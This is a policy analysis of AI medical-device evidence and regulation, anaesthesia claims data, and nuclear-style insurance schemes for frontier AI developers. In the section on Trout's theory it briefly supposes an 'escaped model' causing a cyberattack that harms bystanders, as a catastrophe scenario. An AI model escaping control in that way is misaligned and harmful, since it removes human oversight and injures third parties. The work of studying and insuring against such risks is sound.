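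For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of every AI device authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows new patients according to a plan. Three had evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

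The title is slightly too strong, because a search like this misses trials that don't name the product. Some devices, such as software that makes a scan less grainy, can also be shown to be useful without a trial that measures deaths. But even if Lunde found only one in ten of the relevant studies, about 98 per cent of devices would still have no evidence on patient outcomes.

Siontis and colleagues studied the summaries that the FDA published when it authorised 903 devices, according to RAPS (2025), an association for regulatory specialists. Almost a quarter of the summaries stated that the maker had done no performance study. Another 505 summaries described a clinical performance study, but only 41 of those studies were prospective and 12 were randomised. Fewer than a third of these clinical studies gave separate results for men and women.

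Testing at several hospitals matters because software can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanners and patients. In a 2021 study of 130 devices, Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford found no public report of testing at more than one site for 93 of them. They also trained models to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays, each using data from one of three hospitals, and the models did substantially worse on X-rays from the other two. Nonbinding FDA draft guidance from January 2025 suggests testing at three or more US sites in different regions.

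FDA reviewers see the full submission, so the evidence is probably better than these summaries suggest. A hospital considering the device sees only the summary, unless the maker agrees to share more.

Recalls give some idea of what the checks missed. IntuitionLabs cites a study which found that makers had recalled 5.8 per cent of 691 devices. Tinglong Dai and colleagues later found that 60 of 950 devices accounted for 182 recalls, and that over 40 per cent of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall often means a software fix rather than withdrawal from sale, and faults are more likely to surface in widely used products. An unused device might never be recalled, so a low recall rate is weak evidence of safety.

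### Approving an update before it exists

A device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker can get certain changes approved along with the original device. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker can then release any update that follows the plan without another submission.

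Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding on adults' brain scans so that a radiologist looks at those scans first. The company's plan allows retraining on more adult scans. Each new version must pass a test on 2,000 stored scans, 400 of which show a bleed. The developers may not train on any of these 2,000 scans.

| Result | Limit in the plan | Current version | Update A | Update B |
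|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found, out of 400 | At least 368 | 370 | 380 | 384 |
| False alarms, out of 1,600 | At most 128 | 120 | 112 | 104 |
| Bleeds found on one older type of scanner, out of 50 | At least 45 | 46 | 47 | 41 |

The company can release update A as soon as it has documented the results and told users what has changed. Update B is better overall, but hospitals with the older scanner would get worse software. The update falls outside the plan because it fails one of the limits, so the company has to fix it or make a new submission.

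The company would also need a new submission to sell the software for children, even if it performed very well on their scans, because the plan covers only adults. A version that shows emergency doctors which patients can go home would need one too, because that is a new use and a missed bleed would do much more harm than it does when a radiologist still reads every scan.

Setting the limits in advance is clearly better than the federal contract clause for language models, which lets the supplier decide whether a change was bad enough to report. But a company that tries 20 versions on the same 2,000 scans could still release one that did well only by chance, so a good plan also limits how often the company can reuse the scans.

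The FDA began accepting manufacturers' plans for future device updates as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised such plans, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Only 10.2 per cent of new AI clearances in 2025 included one, and researchers don't yet know why. Perhaps many manufacturers can't predict their updates well enough to set limits on them, or find it easy enough to file another 510(k) submission.

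### The FDA's position on generative AI

According to Mesko, the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI or a large language model by September 2026. The agency published a discussion paper on such devices on 18 August. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither guidance nor a change of policy, so makers still have no specific standard to meet.

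*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk by how much the software does on its own and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A product would first be tested on benchmarks of medical knowledge and safety behaviour. The maker would then check it under more realistic conditions, for instance by running it silently alongside doctors or having it talk to people trained to act as patients.

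The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice, even where its guidance allows it. This approach looks reasonable for a tool that drafts notes for a doctor to correct, but much less so for one that advises patients directly. If a chatbot handled 100,000 consultations a month, 1 per cent of them urgent, and failed to recognise 5 per cent of the urgent ones, it would miss 300 urgent cases in the six months before a review.

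Many of these products will run on another company's foundation model. Covington explains that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, although model developers could voluntarily file information with the FDA for makers to cite. A change control plan works badly for these products, because a maker can't test an update in advance if its supplier changes the model without notice. The FDA asked for suggestions on how contracts and technical controls could deal with this problem.

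RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments arrived. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that hospitals and doctors' groups want makers held responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That seems right for faults in the model, but it is less convincing when a hospital uses a tool on patients it wasn't designed for.

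AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Covington warns that formal policy could still take years, because key guidance on earlier kinds of AI came long after a first discussion paper in 2019.

### What hospitals and payers add

A hospital can test software on its own patients before relying on it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan did this with a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Over about 38,000 hospital stays, the model, made by the medical records company Epic, missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 per cent of patients. The FDA had never reviewed the model, and a hospital that trusted Epic's own figures would have expected much better results.

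Many hospitals skip this step. In a 2023 survey, 65 per cent of US hospitals used predictive models, and 61 per cent of those had checked a model's accuracy on their own data. A single hospital may also have too few cases to measure accuracy precisely. If the brain-scan software found 46 of 50 bleeds at one hospital, its true detection rate there could be from about 81 to 98 per cent. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their results could narrow this range to about 89 to 94 per cent.

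Public payers can demand evidence on behalf of many hospitals at once. The table compares England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS), with Germany's scheme for digital health applications and with Medicare, the US programme mainly for people over 65.

| | NICE | German scheme | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Whether to recommend a product to the NHS | Whether public insurers must pay for an app | Whether to pay, and how much |
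| Evidence | Three tiers. Tools that save staff time need the least, tools for managing one's own health need more, and tools that diagnose or treat need studies of effectiveness | A comparative study showing a medical benefit or a better process of care | Care must be "reasonable and necessary", with no fixed tiers for AI |
| If evidence is incomplete | May recommend use while hospitals collect data, or use only in research | May list a lower-risk app provisionally for a year, with a possible extension | May pay only for patients in an approved study |

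These demands can keep a product out of ordinary care even when it is legally on sale. In 2023, NICE found too little evidence for AI that checks chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer and called for more research before wider use. But in early 2025, it said hospitals could use four AI products that help find broken bones, provided further evidence was collected during use. A health professional still looks at those X-rays, so the risk from a missed fracture is fairly low.

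Medicare pays nothing extra for most AI that reads scans, so hospitals must cover the cost from their usual fee. In 2020 it made an exception, agreeing to pay up to $1,040 per patient for software from Viz.ai that alerts stroke specialists to a blocked artery. The case for paying rested largely on faster treatment. Speed is a sensible measure for strokes, because delay destroys brain tissue, but it doesn't by itself show that more patients recovered.

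### Whether payers' demands produced new trials

The German scheme is the clearest case. Every app in it already had the CE mark it needed for sale, and most makers had obtained it without a randomised trial. According to the German insurers' national association, only about a fifth of the apps could prove a benefit when they joined. The rest had to produce a comparative study within a year or two or leave the scheme. Nearly all the makers chose randomised trials, although the rules also accept weaker designs.

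Some of these trials might have happened anyway, but a deadline with national reimbursement at stake is a strong reason to finish one. Several apps left the list after failing to show a benefit. The trials were not always good, since participants usually knew whether they had the app and many dropped out. Most of the apps are structured courses for problems such as depression, and many contain little AI.

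Insurers carry much of the cost while they wait for trial results, because the maker sets the price for the first year. If an app costs €500 and doctors prescribe it to 10,000 people in that year, insurers spend €5 million even if the trial later shows that it doesn't work.

Medicare has occasionally brought about a clinical trial by refusing to pay for a treatment outside it. In the 1990s, US surgeons began removing damaged lung tissue from people with severe emphysema, which they could do without a regulator's approval. Medicare stopped paying for the operation in general and then covered it only within a national trial. The trial enrolled 1,218 patients and found no overall survival advantage, but it identified one group who benefited and another who faced a high risk of dying soon after surgery. Without the payment rule, surgeons would have found it much harder to recruit patients, who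 could have bought the operation elsewhere.

A new US pilot lets payment come before authorisation. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes how makers can offer certain unauthorised, lower-risk devices for use in Medicare-funded care while they collect data for a later FDA submission. The devices need not use AI. The FDA expects to accept up to about ten makers in each of four areas of chronic illness. Dexcom became the first participant in July 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*).

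The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that pays according to patients' results rather than the services they receive (Landi (2026), *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). Medicare will also publish results adjusted for how ill the patients were, according to McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*.

Paying for results doesn't show whether the device caused them. People tend to seek help when their blood pressure is unusually high, and it often falls afterwards without any change in treatment. If patients' pressure falls by an average of 10 points with the device and would have fallen by 6 without it, the device lowered it by only 4. The FDA suggests that makers submit performance goals and a statistical plan, but it doesn't explicitly ask for a comparison group. It may also waive its usual rules on informed consent and ethical review. The pilot could well produce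 more data than the 510(k) route and still not show whether the devices caused the results.

### The anaesthesia Closed Claims Project

Malpractice insurers' files on harmed patients are another kind of evidence. In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project to learn from these files. Anaesthetists visited insurers, read the files of closed cases, and recorded on a standard form what had gone wrong and whether better monitoring could have prevented it.

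Pooling the files revealed patterns that one insurer might have missed. Among the first 900 or so claims, the project found 14 healthy patients whose hearts had stopped unexpectedly during spinal anaesthesia. In 1990, Robert Caplan and colleagues reported that breathing problems accounted for 522 of 1,541 claims, and that 85 per cent of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. The reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented 72 per cent of these injuries.

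They had in mind the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. A capnograph quickly shows whether a breathing tube has gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. The society made pulse oximetry standard in 1990 and soon afterwards required a carbon dioxide check on the position of breathing tubes.

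### How many deaths did the project prevent?

Trout and colleagues write that the project turned pooled data into practices that "helped drive a sharp reduction in fatalities". The commonly cited fall in deaths caused by anaesthesia, from about 1 in 5,000 operations in the early 1980s to 1 in 200,000 or fewer by the late 1990s, is based on studies with different patients and different definitions of an anaesthetic death. Robert Lagasse, who reviewed the evidence in 2002, found a rate of about 1 in 13,000 at his own hospitals and doubted that the improvement was nearly that large.

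The timing also limits how much credit the project deserves. Harvard's hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985, and the society issued national ones in 1986, before the project had published its main findings. Claims data did play a part at Harvard, but they came from a single insurer's study of its own losses, not from the pooled project. Anaesthetists made up about 3 per cent of the doctors that insurer covered but accounted for about 12 per cent of its payouts.

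Harvard's results are encouraging but statistically weak. Its hospitals recorded 10 serious anaesthetic accidents among about 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the standards and one among 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, the later period would have had about three accidents on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 17 per cent of the time.

A large randomised trial of pulse oximetry was also inconclusive. Danish researchers assigned about 20,000 patients to surgery with or without it. The monitored group did no better on serious complications or deaths, although staff noticed many more falls in blood oxygen. If anaesthesia kills 1 patient in 10,000, only one such death would be expected in each group, so a trial of this size could easily miss the effect of a device that prevented half of such deaths.

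The project's own data suggest that monitoring was not the main explanation. In 2006, Frederick Cheney and colleagues examined its claims from 1975 to 2000 and found that the share involving death or permanent brain damage had fallen steadily, beginning well before the new monitors arrived. They concluded that the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the two devices. Their finding is not decisive, because the share of claims involving death does not measure the death rate, and patients saved by a monitor do not appear in the files. But safer drugs, better training and improved anaesthetic machines also arrived in the same years and may have contributed.

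The monitors probably saved some lives, since they give staff time to act before a lack of oxygen does permanent harm. The project probably helped make them compulsory sooner, but it likely accounts for only a small share of the overall fall in deaths. Insurers could copy its method for AI by pooling their files on failed agents, but they would also need to count how often customers use the agents. Without that count, they could not tell whether a new safeguard had reduced the failure rate. The anaesthesia record lacks a comparable count, which makes it hard to interpret.

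## Nuclear power and proposals for insuring frontier AI developers

Insurers of US nuclear plants have had only one major accident to learn from, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, whereas anaesthetists could learn from well over a thousand closed malpractice claims. The insurers therefore rely heavily on inspections. A federal law also makes plant owners share the cost of a very large accident. Some researchers want a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable models.

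### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the early years of nuclear power, US utilities largely refused to build reactors because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to guarantee money for accident victims and to free private companies from the threat of enormous claims, according to the *2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* (Doane, 2021).

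The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, explains how the Price-Anderson Act works now in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, which costs about $1.1 million a year for a single-reactor site. Only American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies, sells this cover. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. A court can add a 5 per cent surcharge.

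If an accident does $5 billion of damage to the public, ANI pays the first $500 million and reactor owners cover the rest, paying about $47 million for each reactor. The owner of the reactor that had the accident pays no more per reactor than the other owners.

Both layers and the surcharge would cover about $16.3 billion of the damage from a $20 billion accident. Congress would have to decide what to do about the other $3.7 billion, and the Act does not name a source of funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). An accident could cost much more than $20 billion. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation for the Fukushima accident would come to 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion. Victims might also wait a long time, because owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year and would take more than six years to pay the full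 $158 million.

The NRC separately requires $1.06 billion of cover at each site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, sells this cover. After heavy losses, NEIL can charge policyholders another ten times their annual premium, though it has never done so, according to the rating agency AM Best.

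After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, so the accident did far more financial damage inside the plant than outside it.

### Inspections and premiums

Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspect plants to help set terms and prices, and they recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less severe. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* says these visits supplement inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. A plant's Engineering Rating Factor reflects matters such as radiation exposure, significant incidents, the condition of the containment building and the plant's regulatory record.

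When the first layer of cover was $160 million, this rating could cut a plant's premium by up to 20 per cent or raise it by up to 30 per cent. The best-rated plant could therefore pay about 38 per cent less than an otherwise identical plant with the worst rating. The average premium was then about $800,000, so the difference could reach $400,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns that in ten hours. Few owners would make an expensive repair for such a discount, though they might well do so to avoid a shutdown.

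Trout reports that ANI's ratings correlate with NRC reports and with INPO's safety index. The correlation is reassuring, but it arises partly because a plant's regulatory record counts towards its rating.

### Why plant owners police one another

Shared losses give each owner a fairly weak reason to care about other companies' plants. Suppose $5 million of inspections at a badly run plant would reduce the chance of the $5 billion accident by 1 percentage point. The owners would together save $45 million on average, but the owner of one other reactor would save only about $470,000 and so would not pay for the inspections by itself. If the owners split the bill across all 95 reactors, each reactor's share would be about $53,000.

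The owners therefore needed a joint body. Congress added the shared second layer in 1975, but Trout notes that the industry could not police itself effectively until after Three Mile Island. The accident strengthened the owners' motive by turning the public against every plant. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to emerge, and other owners pressed them to settle.

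The industry set up INPO after the accident to inspect plants, grade them and spread good practice. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once forced out a plant owner's senior executives by passing damaging information to the NRC.

A federal insurance rule in effect makes it compulsory for nuclear plant operators to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private safety body. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to carry insurance for the cost of cleaning up the site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells this insurance, and it insures only INPO members. NEIL also uses INPO's inspections in its underwriting.

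It is much harder to say how far insurers made plants safer. ANI already insured Three Mile Island, and its cover and inspections did not prevent the accident. Trout writes that critical safety incidents have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers", but the NRC tightened its rules and INPO began inspections in the same period. The NRC can also close a plant, which is a far greater threat than a higher premium.

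*Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) examines how government, insurers and power companies developed the system together. Crediting all three is fairer than crediting any one of them. American Nuclear Insurers could estimate its contribution by listing its recommendations that neither the Nuclear Regulatory Commission nor the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had already made, and checking how often plant owners acted on them.

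### When Trout expects insurance to reduce harm

Trout set out a general theory in December 2025, based on research he did before joining AIUC. It starts from the premise that insurance can reduce harm only where companies already take too little care. Insurance tends to make companies less careful, a problem known as moral hazard, so the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions have to more than offset this effect.

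The next premise is that companies take less care to avoid harming bystanders than to avoid harming customers. A customer whose chatbot keeps making mistakes can switch to a competitor. Someone injured in a cyberattack by an escaped model was never a customer, so the developer has less commercial reason to protect them.

Trout also argues that companies neglect rare disasters because managers may leave before one happens and founders tend to be overconfident. In addition, a company cannot pay more than it has, and it may expect the government to help if the damage is large enough.

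He finds most of these problems in frontier AI, where competition makes them worse. A developer that funds safety research pays the whole cost, while its rivals share the benefit. A disaster at one developer could also turn the public against all of them. He worries less about bankruptcy, at least for the largest companies. He treats $20 billion in damages as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Microsoft or Alphabet could pay that much themselves, but smaller start-ups probably could not.

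His last premise is that insurers work harder at prevention when they have a few large policies and cannot safely wait to learn about the risk from claims. Specialist insurers and mutuals tend to be best at prevention, and an insurer without competitors keeps more of the benefit of its safety research. Clear, strict liability also encourages prevention.

Trout concludes from these premises that insurance would help most with catastrophic accidents that harm third parties, and that the law should require frontier developers to insure against them. He expects much less from a broad requirement that covers chatbots' everyday mistakes.

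The argument is coherent, but Trout does not estimate the size of any of these effects. The pollution studies he cites fit his conclusion. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from large risks such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, while insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it. But insurers can check a tank's age and material, whereas nobody has a comparably reliable list of features that make a frontier model safe.

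Trout replies that even crude prices would help. If premiums rose with a model's use, developers would have a reason not to deploy it too widely. That would reduce exposure, but a developer with excellent safeguards would pay as much as a careless one whose model was used just as much.

Trout also argues that insurers can price catastrophes with very little data. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 study of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

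The insurers' rate of one serious accident per 400 reactor-years is higher than the later record suggests. US reactors have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another serious accident, while the insurers' rate implies about ten. The insurers may have been right about the reactors of the 1970s, which owners have since made safer. Premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may never have thought the risk was that high.

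### What cover frontier developers have

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only a fifth of a loss as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement shows that developers can already face losses well beyond the insurance they can buy, though it provides little evidence of how much a catastrophe would cost.

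Trout expects developers' ordinary policies to cover many small losses from AI, unless insurers add exclusions. These policies offer less protection against catastrophes because they almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one error.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe cover for about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. ANI charges about 0.2 per cent of the limit for a single-reactor site, so AI cover would cost roughly 27 to 45 times as much per dollar of cover. The difference mostly reflects the insurers' uncertainty, since they have no record of AI catastrophes.

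### Six proposals and the evidence they require

The proposals in the table could be combined. The SAFETY Act, a 2002 US law, protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology from lawsuits. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies how outsiders should audit AI companies.

| Proposal | How it would work | Evidence from the developer | Who would see it |
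|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | Developers own an insurer together | Safeguards, test results and incidents | The mutual's staff, and rivals if its rules allow |
| Compulsory catastrophe cover | Developers must insure against named disasters | Whatever the insurer asks for | The insurer; the government sees proof of cover |
| Federal backstop | The government pays losses above a set level | None, unless the law adds a condition | The government, if it asks |
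| SAFETY Act-style certification | The government approves a product and limits the developer's liability | Safety tests and hazard analyses | Government reviewers, in confidence |
| Licensed verification organisation | A state licenses private bodies to check developers | Results measured against the state's safety goals | The organisation, and the state when it reviews the licence |
| AVERI's audit levels | Outside auditors examine the developer in varying depth | Documents and limited tests at first, then staff interviews and deeper access | The auditor, with a summary for outsiders |

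Under Trout's version of compulsory insurance, each frontier developer would need at least $2 billion of cover for specific disasters, such as an attack with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers could not exclude those disasters. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because it would have little independence. The Price-Anderson Act, as reproduced by OpenJurist, is more permissive and lets the first layer of cover include self-insurance.

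Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse if the required cover is much more than $500 million, so a mandate alone could stop developers from operating. He would prefer developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could make insurers sell the cover through a joint pool like ANI, which insures reactors. Premiums would be higher than with a mutual, and relations with the developers would be less friendly.

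A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, which would help with the shortage of outside experts. But this could expose members' secrets to their rivals, so the mutual would need to keep each member's test results from the others. Trout explains that US law exempts insurers from many federal antitrust rules but does not let them organise a boycott. A mutual that turned away a reckless developer might therefore have to defend its decision in court.

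A federal backstop requires the least evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover or raised prices sharply. The premium for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold relative to its cover. The government responded by promising to pay part of insurers' losses from future attacks. It charges insurers nothing in advance for this promise, and Trout cites evidence that they took less care than insurers in comparable foreign schemes. An AI backstop could require insurers to model disaster scenarios and report which developers they cover, which would give officials some idea of the exposure.

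Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. An earthquake bond can use a measured magnitude as its trigger, but an AI bond would need an equally clear way to decide whether a model had caused the disaster.

### Certification, licensed verifiers and audits

Under the SAFETY Act, the Department of Homeland Security reviews a product's design and tests. Designation, the lower of two awards, caps the seller's liability for a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the department requires. Certification, the higher award, adds a defence that usually defeats a lawsuit unless the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in its application. Designations last five to eight years, but a similar award for a frontier model would be out of date within months unless each new version had to pass another review.

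The threat of losing legal protection would give developers a good reason to tell reviewers the truth. But the protection would leave victims with less compensation if the reviewers missed something, and a developer could deserve it on the available evidence and still cause a disaster.

With licensed verification organisations, the state sets safety goals and private bodies decide how to check whether developers meet them. Connecticut's pilot scheme will be an early trial of such bodies. Competition between verifiers might produce better tests, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose their verifier. The state could reduce that danger by assigning verifiers itself and publishing how often models approved by each verifier later caused serious incidents. Catastrophes are too rare for these records to reveal a bad verifier, so the state would also have to repeat some of the verifiers'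 tests.

The four AVERI assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues would help an insurer or regulator decide how far to trust an audit. The lowest level accepts most of a company's statements unchecked, which seems too weak a basis for $2 billion of cover. The second is a more sensible minimum until the top two become feasible. An audit alone doesn't provide compensation after an accident, so it would work best as a condition of insurance or legal protection.

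### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Frontier AI has far fewer companies to share a loss. The $4.5 billion above ANI's layer comes to $47 million per reactor, but five AI developers would owe $900 million each. These larger shares would give developers a stronger reason to police one another. If $5 million of inspections cut the chance of such a loss by 1 percentage point, each developer would save $9 million on average, enough to justify paying the full $5 million itself.

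A larger problem is that AI systems change much faster than reactors. A reactor runs for decades, and its owner needs the NRC's approval for changes that would noticeably raise the risk. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. If that continued through a one-year policy, agents at renewal could complete tasks eight times as long as agents could when the underwriter examined them. A catastrophe policy would therefore need to require a new assessment before a major release as well as at renewal.

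Nuclear engineers also have an agreed definition of the accident they most want to prevent, which is damage to the reactor's core. They have methods for estimating its probability from the failure of pumps, valves and power supplies. AI developers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. Trout points out that testers can attack a live model cheaply, whereas nobody can melt down a reactor as a test. This makes it easier to find weaknesses in AI models, but it helps less with estimating how often a criminal will exploit one or how many people would die.

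INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC, which can revoke a plant's licence. No US federal agency licenses frontier models in the same way, so a mutual would have less power over a member that ignored its advice. Most US utilities in 1979 were also local monopolies and lost no customers by sharing safety lessons. AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety technique may reveal how a model works.

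Even nuclear insurance rules can become outdated as technology changes. Doane warned in 2021 that a plant with several small reactors, each under 100 megawatts, might need only the first layer of cover. Ten 90-megawatt reactors could produce as much power as one large reactor without having to help pay for other plants' accidents. An AI insurance mandate that applied only above a training-compute threshold could leave a similar gap if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute.

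### Would a cap or backstop weaken care?

Heyes, in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, argues that the Price-Anderson Act has largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside the plant. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) adds that because the Act pools losses, owners have no financial reason to consider the dangers specific to their site. A plant near a large city could do much more damage than a remote one, yet both owe the same share after an accident elsewhere. The first-layer premium reflects location, but it is small.

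Trout replies that a sufficiently high cap does little harm, because companies stop taking extra precautions beyond a certain level of damage anyway. A power company with $10 billion in assets cannot lose more than $10 billion, whether the law makes it liable for $16 billion or $100 billion. This is a fair defence of the cap, but it doesn't answer the objection to pooling, because the same company, if it owned one reactor, would owe at most about $166 million through the shared layer for an accident of its own.

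Reactor owners have their own reason to prevent accidents, because they could lose the plant and face a large cleanup bill. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost many times what insurers paid the public. Governments find it hard to refuse help after a disaster, so it makes sense to collect private money first. Doane reports that the federal promise to pay has effectively been unnecessary for large reactors since 1982, because private layers of coverage had grown enough to replace it. The public still carries the risk of an accident whose damage exceeds the liability cap, so Heal and Kunreuther ask whether private insurance could cover more.

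An AI developer that caused a disaster might not lose anything comparable to a reactor. If a criminal used its model to make a weapon, its data centres would still work and it could still sell other models, though customers might leave and a government might intervene. An AI insurance scheme should therefore make the responsible developer pay a large part of the loss. Suppose five developers formed a mutual with a $500 million deductible, and one of them caused a $2 billion loss. That developer would pay the first $500 million plus a fifth of the rest, or $800 million, and the others would pay $300 million each. If it had hidden bad test results, it could owe the whole $2 billion. The mutual would pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer.
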